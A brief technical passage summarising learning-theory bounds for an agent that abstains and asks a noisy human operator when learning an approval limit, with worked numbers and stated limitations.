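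The learner updates only on requests where it abstained, so the method also works for an agent that gets answers only when it asks. On average, the learner makes at most one more mistake than the true limit would, measured against the operator's noisy answers. It asks at most on the order of (ln T)² needless questions. For η = 5% and 10,000 requests, M is 182 and Heinzler's bound allows about 4,860 needless questions, almost half of all requests. For a million requests, it allows about 23,100, or 2.3%.

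The batches protect only against independent errors, so an operator who always approves purchases slightly above the limit will mislead the learner once the disputed range is narrow enough. Heinzler found good bounds significantly harder to prove for richer classes, and the thesis gives none for conjunctive rules like the file agent's.
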